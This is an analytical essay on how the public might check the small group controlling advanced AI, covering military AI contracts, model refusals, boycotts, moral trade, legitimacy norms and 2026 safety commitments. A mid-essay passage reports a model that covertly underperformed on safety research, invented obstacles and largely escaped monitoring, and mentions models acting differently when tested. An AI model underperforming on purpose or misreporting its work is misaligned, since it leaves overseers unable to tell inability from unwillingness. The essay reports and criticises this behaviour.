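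In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI describes terms different from those Anthropic had refused. It lists the same two limits as Anthropic and adds a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI keeps the model on its own cloud, runs its own safety software and involves its own cleared staff. Anthropic had its limits only in writing, and could neither enforce them technically nor see how the Department used Claude. OpenAI argues that this difference makes its own limits easier to enforce.

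The contract is weaker in one respect, because it bars the model from directing autonomous weapons on its own only where law or Department policy requires human control. OpenAI says the contract refers to those rules as they stand now, so the limit would still apply if the rules later changed. Three days after the deal, OpenAI added wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through data bought from companies, which was one of Amodei's main complaints. His refusal may have contributed to this by drawing public attention to the subject, though OpenAI describes the change as clarifying what both sides already intended.

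Officials mostly obeyed. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately after Trump's post, and a message inside the State Department told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Officials moved quickly in February even though the District Court later found much of what the government had done unlawful. Few people would risk a career over which chatbot their office uses, so the officials' speed is weak evidence of how they would treat an order to fire on a crowd. But it suggests that officials won't check whether an order is legal unless it strikes them as wrong.

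### Could AI systems do the refusing?

If AI systems replace soldiers and clerks, their developers could train them to refuse some of the orders those people might have refused. Anthropic has tried to do this with Claude. In January 2026 it published a constitution describing the character and values it wants the model to have. The constitution compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and asks it to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a seizure of power has always needed. Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately. The Gentle Light notes in its summary of the document that this applies even if the request comes from Anthropic.

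Claude is supposed to decide what counts as illegitimate by considering whether someone is gaining power by a fair process or by fraud and force, whether courts, elections and a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. The eleven could pass this test, because they bought the forest legally and cut it down openly. The rule is about who gains power and how, and doesn't cover every use of power that the public hates.

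OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In the 2025 version, OpenAI says nobody should use its models for persecution or mass surveillance, and that it won't allow people to use them to erode participation in civic life. The spec ranks OpenAI's basic rules above anything a business or user asks for. Customers therefore have no authority to override those rules, but OpenAI still decides what the rules are.

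Copies of one AI model may respond to the same order almost identically, which could make refusal a weaker or stronger check than it is among soldiers. If twenty guards decide independently and each has a 19% chance of refusing, there is a 98.5% chance that at least one will refuse. If twenty copies of a model all behave identically, that chance falls to 19%. But if the developer has trained the model to refuse reliably, all twenty copies will refuse, regardless of what the others do, and a general can't deter them by punishing one.

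Models already refuse some requests from governments, occasionally by mistake. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. According to the District Court, Anthropic worked with the agency to adapt the model to its needs. That was a sensible fix for a health agency, and it shows that a developer can remove refusals that interfere with a customer's work.

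It is harder to test whether a model would refuse to help someone seize power. A tester can ask for help with a coup, but a real plotter would probably split the job into ordinary-looking pieces, such as a guard rota, a change to a payroll system and a list of who has keys to a building. A model might refuse the obvious request but do every piece, and it might also behave differently if it recognises the test.

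The clearest recent evidence of a model acting on ethical doubts is *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, in which OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research and about 16% when told it was research into making AI more capable. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts but did not find the exact cause, and its monitoring mostly missed the behaviour.

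Workers who dislike an order have always been able to work slowly, and sometimes this has done good. In this case it looks like a poor way to make decisions reflect public values. OpenAI hadn't asked for it, and the public didn't know about it and might well have wanted the safety research done. Some of the tasks were questionable, such as teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI conceded that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. People can argue about whether an open refusal was right, but if a model only pretends to try, the developer can't tell from the bad result whether it was unable or unwilling.

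Anthropic asks Claude to refuse openly. *Deconstruct* (2026), a critical commentary on Claude's constitution, quotes a passage under which Claude may act "like a conscientious objector" but should not resist by illegitimate means, such as lying, sabotaging work or fighting shutdown or retraining. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since a model that resisted correction would be dangerous if its values were wrong. But a controller who meets a refusal can then switch the model off and train another, much as General Xu Qinxian's superiors replaced him when he refused.

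### Who can change the rules

The people whose orders are most likely to need refusing also write the rules on what an AI system refuses. If the eleven own the company that trains the forest machines, they can decide what the machines will refuse. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, finds protections against concentrated power in many parts of Claude's constitution and also asks how and when Anthropic will amend it. The Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for shaping the model that doesn't bind Anthropic or create legal liability.

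Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders notice a change. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credits the drafters of Claude's constitution with a real contribution to transparency. But the constitution applies to the models Anthropic offers to the general public, and the company says that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Published rules are of little use to the public if the model running the army was trained on different ones. Davidson and colleagues therefore also want independent auditors to examine models, their training data and their training code for hidden loyalties. An auditor with that access could catch a secret change, but that only helps if somebody can make the company reverse it.

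Where the model runs also matters. Anthropic can't alter a copy of Claude after the Department has deployed it, which gives more power to whoever holds the copy. Any refusal has to be in the model beforehand, and it stays there until someone installs a new model. OpenAI keeps more power because it can update its safety software on its own cloud at any time. It could block a use that nobody had foreseen, but it could also unblock one under pressure.

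Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no one person command enough of it to stage a coup. Using several suppliers can make refusal more or less effective, depending on how the government divides the work. Suppose each of three suppliers' systems has an 80% chance of refusing an illegal order, independently of the others. If any one of them could do the whole job, the chance that the order is carried out is about 49%, compared with 20% for a single supplier. If the job needs all three, the chance is 0.8%. The Department's eight agreements seem closer to the first arrangement. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) reports that the Department wanted several vendors so as not to depend on one. Avoiding such dependence is ordinary good practice in buying software, but it also makes any single company's refusal easier to ignore.

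Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to taking power, but they think some would be harder to remove because more than one party would have to agree. For example, a government can't by itself switch off limits that a company enforces on its own computers, and a company can't by itself abolish government oversight. They also suggest that leaders may support such limits now because none of them can be sure who would otherwise end up in control, though this reason would no longer hold once one of them was sure.

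The remaining proposal is to build AI that obeys the law whoever gives the orders. This would help most against a coup, which is illegal nearly everywhere. It would not stop an order that is lawful but widely thought wrong, and Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that the law allowed too much. In the forest case, law-abiding machines would start clearing as soon as the eleven told them to. If voters then elected a government that banned clearing, the machines would stop without an inspector or a fine. Obedience to the law would fix the last two steps in the electoral chain, in which officials enforce a ban and controllers comply. Voters would still have to succeed at the earlier steps, and somebody other than the eleven would have to check that the machines' training had not changed since the election.

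## Checking whether spending and bargaining carry public values

A soldier can refuse to fire and an engineer can refuse to write code. Most people don't hold jobs like these, but anyone with money can refuse to buy. If the eleven controllers sell anything, the public can reward or punish what they do by choosing what to buy, without winning an election or persuading anybody inside the company.

People can use spending to influence a company in three ways. They can buy the products they approve of, and this ordinary demand leads companies to make more of them. They can boycott a company until it changes its conduct, even if they like what it sells. Or they can make a moral trade, offering the company or its owners something in return for the change.

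In all of these, people count in proportion to what they can spend, so one person with a million dollars counts as much as a thousand people with a thousand dollars each.

### Voting for better eggs and buying the cheap ones

Even when people have money, their shopping can be a poor guide to their values. In *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, Woolley (2026) reports that 63% of California voters supported Proposition 12, a 2018 ban on the sale of eggs from caged hens, when 70% of the eggs sold in the state came from caged hens. Shops already stocked cage-free eggs for about a dollar more per dozen, but only 25% of consumers bought them. In *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap*, Vukina, Oh and Moschini (2025) matched votes to store sales in 18,837 voting precincts and found a lower cage-free share, about 15%. They also found that the share of people voting for the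 ban was on average 47 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of eggs sold.

Voters and shoppers may simply have been answering different questions. A shopper who pays the extra dollar helps a few hens at most, while a successful ban helps all of them because everyone else has to pay too. Vukina and colleagues turn this into a model. Suppose each dozen caged eggs that anyone buys bothers a person by an amount λ, measured in dollars. That person will buy cage-free eggs only if λ is at least as large as the difference in price, but will support a ban if

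λ > (price difference) / (1 + N)

where N is the number of other people buying caged eggs. With a difference of $1 and 999 other buyers, a shopper pays extra only if each dozen bothers them by at least a dollar. The same person votes for the ban if each dozen bothers them by more than a tenth of a cent.

Woolley estimated that the median Californian consumer would pay only 11 cents extra for a dozen cage-free eggs, while the median voter valued Proposition 12 at about $20 a year, $17 of it for the improvement in the treatment of hens generally. After allowing for the influence of local tastes on local prices, Woolley also found less support where the ban would cost shoppers more. This suggests that people weren't voting for the ban only to feel virtuous, since a single vote is free and those voters would have had little reason to consider the price of eggs.

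A laboratory experiment complicates this explanation. In *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019), people chose snacks to buy with real money, including an expensive cookie made with cage-free eggs and a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for everyone in their group. Lusk's *Why don't we vote like we shop?* reports that about 80% of those who had chosen a snack made with eggs from caged hens voted for the ban. Some may not have realised what they were buying, but even with clear information, the share of votes for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases.

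The gap was smaller in groups of about fifty than in groups of about five, though it should have been larger if people support bans because bans help more hens. This doesn't refute the explanation, because fifty cookies contain so few eggs that participants may not have seen much difference. Still, Lusk had no good answer and suggested that people may just have different preferences as citizens than as shoppers.

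Some people also want a problem solved at someone else's expense. Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019), in *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, asked over 3,500 people about hypothetical social causes. Close to 20% said they would vote for a law but give no money of their own. In AAEA's *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, Norwood says most of these people wanted somebody else to pay, while others trusted the government more than charities or thought taxes were more practical. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes an experiment in which some participants had $3.50 and others had 10 cents. At most a third of the richer participants would give as much as $1.20 when each decided alone, but about half voted for transfers that all of them would have to make.

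Whatever the explanation, anyone judging Californians' values by egg sales would have concluded that most didn't mind cages. If AI weakened elections and left shopping as people's main influence, a view like opposition to cages would lose much of its effect even if nobody changed their mind.

### Boycotting an AI company

People may also leave a boycott to others, since one customer's absence makes little difference. Boycotts are more likely to work when the people who object make up a large share of the company's customers. In December 1955, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up about three-quarters of the city's bus passengers, began a boycott of its segregated buses that lasted over a year. It cost the bus company much of its income, but the city desegregated the buses only after the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against bus segregation. The sociologist Brayden King, who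 studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005, found that companies were also more likely to give way when a boycott got a lot of media attention.

OpenAI faced a boycott in early 2026, when it agreed to supply the Department of War just after Anthropic had refused the Department's terms. According to Sensor Tower data in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), the number of Americans deleting the ChatGPT app rose 295% in a day on 28 February, and one-star reviews rose 775%. *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that Claude had reached the top of Apple's App Store.

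Use changed much less. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell 13% that Saturday, but by Sunday were only 2% below the previous week. On Monday its daily users worldwide rose 3%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's, so even if Claude had doubled its audience by drawing every new user away from ChatGPT, ChatGPT would have lost less than 2% of its own.

OpenAI added its wording against deliberate surveillance of Americans within three days of the deal, while people were still deleting the app. The boycott may have contributed to that change, but OpenAI kept the contract, which was worth up to $200 million. OpenAI would have lost that much revenue if about 830,000 subscribers paying $20 a month had left for a year.

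A campaign called QuitGPT was still urging people to delete ChatGPT in June (Caswell, 2026, *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*). That month, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported that ChatGPT still had over a billion monthly users but that consumers were increasingly choosing Google's Gemini. Google had also agreed to supply the Department's classified networks, so people who left ChatGPT over military work would have had little reason to choose Gemini. Many of those who switched probably had other reasons, so the drop in market share is not clear evidence that the boycott succeeded.

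*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which found that subscribers often cancel or change provider. This makes a boycott easy to join, but it also makes it hard for a company to tell whether customers are leaving because of its conduct or because a rival has a new model. Only 2.9% of consumers in the study's main data paid for any of these services in April 2026, and people who leave a free version don't reduce the company's subscription revenue.

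The eleven would be harder still to boycott, because they are the main customers for their own data centres.

### Would owners pay to keep their customers?

Companies could also lose their customers without a boycott, if AI left people too poor to buy anything. Owners might then have a selfish reason to share their income. *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy* (Saint-Paul, 2025) uses a mathematical model to work out when they would.

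In the model, people buy one of each good, in a fixed order from necessities to luxuries, until their money runs out. Each good has an owner who can mass-produce it, but only with skilled staff, whose wages make them the middle class. AI replaces all these staff, but everyone can still earn an unskilled wage. The owners, whom Saint-Paul calls oligarchs, hold all the political power. They can adopt AI and perhaps tax their own profits to pay everyone a basic income, or they can hold AI back so that the middle class keeps its jobs.

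Once AI is in use, the number of goods each person can afford is

n = w / (p − t(p − c))

where w is the unskilled wage, p is the price of each good, c is the cost of making it, and t is the tax rate on profits. Suppose the wage is $10, every good sells for $1, and each costs 50 cents to make. Without a tax, people buy ten goods. With a tax of one-third, the basic income is $2 and they buy twelve.

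The makers of the first ten goods sell to everyone with or without the tax, so they lose a third of their profits to it and gain nothing. The maker of the twelfth good sells nothing without the tax. With it, this maker keeps about 33 cents of profit per customer, and so would choose a tax of exactly one-third if given the choice. If the government could collect at most a fifth of profits, people could afford only about eleven goods. The maker of the twelfth would then prefer to hold AI back, if the old middle class had been buying that good at a profitable price.

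The outcome therefore depends on who has the most influence over policy:

| Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|
| A maker of necessities | The economy adopts AI, with no basic income |
| A maker of luxuries, if the government can tax enough | The economy adopts AI, with a basic income just large enough for people to buy that luxury |
| A maker of luxuries, if the government can't tax enough | The owners hold AI back |
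| Owners who bid against each other for politicians' support | The economy adopts AI, with no basic income |
| The same bidders, if AI would bring high taxes they can't prevent | The owners hold AI back |

Saint-Paul fully proves the results for a single luxury maker only in the case of two skill levels. For a continuous range of skills, he searched many numerical examples and found none where an owner preferred to hold AI back if high enough taxes were possible.

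Makers of necessities win the bidding because a basic income costs the owners as a group more than it earns them. In the example, total profits after tax fall from $5 per customer with no tax to $4 with a tax of one-third. Luxury makers gain less from the tax than the other owners lose, so they can't outbid them. If owners also valued staying in business for its own sake, luxury makers would bid more to hold AI back and might succeed.

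The public's moral views don't affect any of these decisions. A basic income would give people more to spend on cage-free eggs, but the maker of the twelfth good would set the income's size based only on sales of that good.

A more basic objection is that owners may not need customers. Saint-Paul's model ignores what the owners buy because it assumes there are so few of them. But a family like Carvalho's, which converts its car factory to make household robots, would care mainly about its own consumption. In the model, customers can pay because they still earn wages. If w falls to zero, n is zero at any tax rate, because the only money people could spend would come out of profits on sales to them. The owners would be funding the purchase of their own products, and half of every dollar would go on production costs at each round.

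The objection is weaker for goods that are expensive to develop and cheap to copy. A rich family might build robots for itself but would be less likely to develop a new cancer drug or a new generation of chips without others to share the cost. Owners might therefore need customers for such goods long after they had stopped needing customers for food or furniture, unless AI made development cheap too.

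### Paying controllers to change

If the eleven don't need the public as customers, the public might still offer them a moral trade. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) gives the example of Victoria, a vegetarian, and Paul, who gives a tenth of his income to charities for the world's poor. Neither cares enough about the other's cause to make the same sacrifice for that cause alone. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty if he stops eating meat, and both think the world is better as a result.

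Only one side of a deal needs a moral motive. Victoria could also pay a stranger to give up meat, and the stranger might accept purely for the money. This kind of deal may be the most useful with controllers who don't share the public's views. But nobody freely accepts a deal they consider worse than no deal, so the public has to offer the eleven at least as much as they would lose by changing.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill see great promise in trades where one side cares a lot about an issue and the other hardly at all. For example, if most people had little interest in the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, a minority who cared could pay them to do so. Moorhouse and MacAskill also expect superintelligent AI to find more of these deals and to make contracts that neither side can break. But a contract with the eleven would be unbreakable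 only if they didn't control the AI enforcing it.

The outcome of bargaining can depend on how much people have to offer. Suppose the eleven run automated farms that keep hens in cages. The cages are worth 0.1 units a year to them, and the public would give 1% of its income to end the practice. If the public's income is 50 units a year, it can offer 0.5, five times what the eleven would lose, so they agree to stop using cages. If AI has reduced that income to 2 units, the public can offer only 0.02, which is less than the cages are worth to the eleven, so they keep them.

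People care as much in the second case as in the first, measured by the share of their income they would give, and the eleven are no more attached to the cages. But the public needs an income of at least 10 units to make a successful offer. With an income of 2 units, people would have to give up 5% of it when they could least afford to.

Even the richer public has to collect the money first. Each person might prefer to let the others pay, as many Californians did when buying eggs. If people holding only a fifth of the 50 units gave their 1%, the offer would drop to 0.1, just enough for the eleven to break even. A government could collect the money through taxes if it were willing to listen to the public. But if it could still compel the eleven, it could ban cages without paying them.

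The public would do better with an ally among the controllers. In the forest case, each of the eleven directs almost 9% of the world's AI computing capacity, nearly three times as much as everyone outside the group combined. One controller who cared about the forest could probably pay the other ten to leave it alone. People with a less common view might have no such ally.

How much people can gain from bargaining also depends on what they value. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare two people who each want to devote resources to worshipping a different god with a third who mainly cares about the environment. The two worshippers have little to offer each other, because no act of worship serves both gods, but either could strike a good bargain with the environmentalist. A trade over the forest is therefore promising, as long as the eleven want it for something they could do elsewhere.

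### When an offer invites a threat

Anyone known to pay to end cruelty is a target for extortion. The eleven might have no use for cages but install them anyway, because a public with an income of 50 will pay up to 0.5 to have them removed. If the public pays, it is poorer than it would have been without the scheme. If it refuses, and the eleven carry out the threat to make their next one more believable, the hens suffer in cages that the eleven had no other reason to install.

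Moorhouse and MacAskill think such threats could undo much of the good that trade might do. On many moral views, suffering counts for more than an equal amount of happiness, so threats carried out with only a small fraction of the world's resources could destroy most of the future's value. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they own to people who are more willing. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they haven't looked deeply into the problem, and are unsure whether everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats, or whether it would last.

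The public could announce that it will pay only to end practices the controllers had adopted for their own reasons. That would remove the motive for installing useless cages, but only if the public could tell which cages were useless. The eleven would have a strong incentive to claim they had always wanted cages, and they know far more about their farms than outsiders do.

### What the public would have to own

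The public can use spending and bargaining to influence the people who control advanced AI only while it owns something they want and can't get more cheaply elsewhere. Money works as long as it buys things the controllers can't make for themselves. If robots could make almost everything, people might still own land, minerals, water or voting shares in AI companies. Without any of these, the public would have nothing to offer, even if everyone agreed on what was right.

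Suppose the public with an income of 2 units also owns a valley that the eleven want to flood for a reservoir to cool their data centres. The reservoir would be worth 3 units a year to them. The public, which could offer only 0.02 units in cash, could now offer the valley in return for an end to the cages, and the eleven would gain 2.9 units a year by accepting. The public would then have a choice between keeping the valley and helping the hens.

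The eleven would have no reason to bargain if they could just take the valley, so the public's title to it is worth something in a trade only if taking it by force would leave them worse off than buying it. A court might stop them, for example, or other people might refuse to put up with it.

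## Checking whether norms of legitimacy restrain controllers

In a working democracy, a president who loses an election leaves office, even though he or she still commands the army when the votes are counted. This is partly because of a legitimacy norm, a shared rule about who may rule that people expect one another to defend. The president may follow the norm out of fear of what others would do, or out of a sincere belief that losers ought to leave. The concern here is fear, because sincere belief is a matter of conscience. If the eleven controllers leave the public's valley alone only because they fear a reaction, they will take it once nobody can react.

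### Why people who agree may still do nothing

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem, because a ruler can usually survive the anger of a few people. Citizens have to agree on what counts as a breach, and each has to expect the others to react. If they do, respecting the limits is in the ruler's interest.

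Suppose that farmers and townspeople share the valley, and that losing it would cost each group 3 units. Resisting costs a group 1 unit and succeeds only if both groups do it. These invented numbers give each group the following results:

| What one group does | If the other group resists | If the other group stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Resists | −1 | −4 |
| Stays at home | −3 | −3 |

Both groups would like to resist together, but neither wants to resist alone. A group gains by resisting only if it thinks the chance of the other joining is more than one in three. If success required ten groups, each would have to be about 89% likely to join before resistance was worthwhile for any of them. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, points out that people can all know they would prefer to resist together and still stay home, because each fears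 the others will not show up.

Moral convergence helps most when a ruler targets one group at a time. If the ruler seizes a valley owned entirely by farmers, the townspeople lose nothing and have no material reason to spend 1 unit helping the farmers resist. But if the townspeople think the seizure is wrong, and mind it as much as losing 2 units of their own, they will help whenever they think the farmers are more likely than not to resist. The ruler could still buy them off with a share of the valley worth more than 1 unit.

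Agreement doesn't help people who have no means of reacting. If automated guards can defeat both groups together, the −1 in the table becomes −4. Each group then does better by staying home whatever the other does, even if they share every moral view and trust each other completely.

### Agreeing on what counts as a breach

People with the same values can still disagree about whether someone has broken a rule. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, describe two buyers who deal with the same seller. The threat of a temporary boycott deters the seller from cheating only if both buyers would take part. Each buyer has a private opinion about what counts as cheating, so they need a public authority to classify the seller's conduct, and each has to know that the other follows its rulings. Medieval Iceland had no central police force, but an official called the Law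 Speaker could settle such questions. The authority doesn't have to share either buyer's opinions exactly, but it has to condemn enough of the conduct each buyer objects to that both find it worthwhile to join a boycott.

Elections can do a similar job. People judge a government's performance differently, but everyone knows when the next election is due and can see whether the ruler cancels it. Fearon (2011), in *Self-Enforcing Democracy*, argues that a fixed calendar and known rules therefore help people rebel at the same moment. A careful ruler instead moves in steps that Fearon calls "too small to provide a clear signal that rebellion is called for". Suppose each group in the valley recognises a small step as a breach only a quarter of the time. Farmers who recognise it will think there is at most a 25% chance that the townspeople will act. That is below the one-in-three chance they need,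 so they stay at home.

Ingham argues that officials can weaken a norm without breaking it. In 2016 Republican senators refused to hold hearings on Merrick Garland, President Obama's nominee to the Supreme Court. No written rule required hearings, and Democrats had earlier stalled many of President Bush's judicial nominees. People disagreed about whether the refusal was a breach or hard but legitimate politics. Each side could take the other's reaction as proof that the other cared more about its party than about the rules, and people who suspect this of one another are less likely to resist together next time. Ingham concludes that a would-be autocrat has a reason to seek actions of doubtful legitimacy.

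Members of the public who knew they shared the same moral values would have less reason for such suspicion. They could still disagree about facts, such as whether the eleven had cut down healthy or diseased trees. Ingham notes that ordinary people often judge an official's action by whether the official's opponents protest. That is reasonable if the opponents are well informed, but in the forest case the eleven are probably the best-informed people.

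### Agreement that nobody can see

Nearly everyone may hold a view without knowing that others do. Kuran (1991), in *Now out of Never*, uses this to explain why the East European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everybody. People had hidden their dislike of communist rule, so they misled both their governments and one another about whether an uprising could succeed. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, describes a similar surprise in Iran. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah went into exile, a CIA study found his position very secure. As late as December 1978, aides to Ayatollah Khomeini, who was about to take power, were looking for a country that would accept him when his French visa ran out.

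In Kuran's model, people know that they can't change the outcome alone. They decide what to say in public by comparing the rewards for supporting each side, which grow as that side gains support, with the discomfort of hiding what they think. With made-up numbers, an opponent of the government speaks out if

10S + c > 10(1 − S)

where S is the share of people already speaking out and c is the discomfort of lying. Someone with a c of 3 waits until more than 35% have spoken out. Someone with a c of 8 waits for 10%, and anyone above 10 will speak out alone.

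Small differences between people can then have very large effects. A hundred people might all oppose the government but differ in how many others must protest before they join. If the first person needs no others, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs ninety-nine, all hundred end up protesting. If the second person needs two others instead of one, only the first protests. An honest secret ballot would show 100% opposition in both cases. *MeToo Revolutionary Cascade* adds that even someone who knew how many others each person needed would struggle to predict a revolt, because it also depends on who happens to influence whom.

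Quiet is therefore poor evidence that people have stopped caring about a norm. But AI controllers might be harder to surprise than the Shah was. With access to enough private messages, their systems could perhaps identify the few people willing to speak first, and the controllers could silence or bribe them.

Kuran also weights people by influence, so a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. If influence in the forest case follows computing capacity, everyone outside the eleven could go from silence to open opposition and the weighted total would barely change.

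### Whether legitimacy explains anything

Marquez (2014), in *The Irrelevance of Legitimacy*, doubts that legitimacy does much to explain why governments last. Marquez argues that social scientists who credit a government's survival to its legitimacy combine several different reasons for obedience, some of them inconsistent, and should describe each one separately. For example, people may obey because the police would arrest them or because the state pays their wages, whatever they think of its right to rule. Farley (2013), in *Aztec Legitimacy*, repeats Marquez's example of the Aztecs, who greeted a new ruler with speeches urging him to behave well but also had a saying that the man they had just chosen was already "our lord, our executioner and our enemy".

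Weingast's model is compatible with much of the sceptics' argument. The farmers act out of self-interest, and the ruler backs down because of what they can do, not because anyone believes in his duties. But people with the same interests and weapons may either resist or submit, and a norm can determine which by helping them predict when others will act. The sceptics' case is stronger once people have lost the means to act, because there is then no action for the norm to coordinate.

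One reply to the sceptics is that rulers go to some trouble to look legitimate. *Authoritarian Elections* (Leventoğlu, 2024), citing Hyde and Marinov, reports that over 80% of authoritarian regimes hold elections for a legislature or an executive. Elections cost money and give opponents a chance to organise, so these rulers presumably get something in return.

Rulers may benefit from elections even if nobody believes they are fair. *Elections, Protest, and Alternation of Power* (Little, Tucker and LaGatta, 2013) models elections purely as a public signal of the ruler's popularity, which helps people judge whether a protest would be large enough to succeed. A huge majority, even a doubtful one, might leave opponents unsure how many others share their view. Selectorate theory suggests that a rigged election open to everybody also reminds the few supporters the ruler really depends on how easily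 they could be replaced.

Staged elections may also be meant for other members of the elite. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (2016) presents a model in which elections are the best way for ruling elites to share power among themselves, even if ordinary citizens pose no threat of rebellion. The elections in that model are competitive, so it explains staged ones less well. Foreign governments and lenders may also want a vote, and officials may find it easier to carry out orders from someone who has won one.

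If the pretence is mainly for the public, controllers could drop it once the public can no longer react. If it is for colleagues or foreign governments, it could go on for decades without giving the public any say. The 80% figure shows that rulers care about appearances, but it would be better evidence of restraint if they also gave up things they wanted in order to keep up those appearances.

### Promises and declarations in 2026

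AI companies and governments made several public commitments about AI in 2026, and withdrew at least one. Different people could punish a breach in each case:

| Commitment | Who could punish a breach | How |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Staff, customers, investors, legislators | Leave, buy elsewhere, withhold money, make the promise law |
| Limits proposed by OpenAI's leaders | Rival AI companies | Expose the breach, abandon their own limits |
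| American and Chinese statements on human control | The other government | Restrict trade in chips or minerals, speed up its own programme |
| Britain's proposed compact | Governments that join | Condemn the offender, restrict access to their markets |

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause the development and deployment of its AI if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 it replaced that commitment in a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's reasoning that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A board member, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions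 to avoid slowing development*, compared the old approach to tying oneself to a mast.

Outsiders disagreed about whether this was a breach. Earlier versions had also committed Anthropic to updating the policy regularly, so it could treat the change as a revision. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such promises from AI companies worthless. This resembles the process Ingham describes, in which a doubtful action divides people and leaves them with less trust in the rules. It is hard for outsiders to hold Anthropic to a policy that the company can rewrite. Anthropic called the policy voluntary and had revised it five times by April.

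Anthropic had been much firmer with the Department of War. On the day it dropped its promise to pause, Hegseth demanded that it lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it refused. One difference is that Anthropic could keep those limits by itself, while a pause achieves much less if rivals carry on. If each company would stop once it was sure the others would, they need only a clear line and confidence in one another, like the farmers and townspeople. If some would use a rival's pause to get ahead, the companies also need someone to punish those that do.

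GovAI reports that company frameworks like Anthropic's have been a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Lawmakers can therefore turn a voluntary rule into an enforceable one, though they may copy a weakened version.

The most public condemnation of Anthropic came on 18 November, nine months after it dropped the promise, when a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called it "not a safe AI company". The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons. The Center's newsletter *AISN #86* reported over 1,000 signatures within a week. The Next Web's report, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, points to investors as an audience that might matter, since the company needed them as it prepared to sell shares to the public.

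A public list of names shows each critic how many others there are, information that Kuran's silent opponents lack. But signing requires little sacrifice, and the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster. These groups would probably want opposite remedies. Other companies could also respond to the criticism by making no pledges, so that they can't be accused of breaking any. If Anthropic lost staff or money over the decision, or restored the promise, that would be stronger evidence of a working norm.

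On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a more precise line, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. They suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. The limits would be set using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A number would make a breach easier to recognise, as the Law Speaker's rulings did. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could then stay within the limit on paper while its models improved in ways perplexity didn't measure. Rivals would be the first to suspect this, but the easiest way for them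 to punish it would be to abandon their own limits, which would hurt the public as well as the company that cheated.

The American and Chinese commitments are much vaguer. After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* reports that China's account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Each government is strong enough to hurt the other, but without a common text, either could deny that it had broken any commitment, and neither could easily prove what the other's military software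 was doing.

Britain's proposal could fill some of these gaps. In a speech on the same day as the OpenAI proposal, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. It would cover human oversight, independent checks, beneficial use, and disclosure of risks and incidents. Disclosure may be the easiest duty to enforce, because a government that hid a serious incident would struggle to explain itself if the facts came out. Britain has yet to persuade the other governments to sign, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law. For now, then, no court could enforce the compact, even in Britain.

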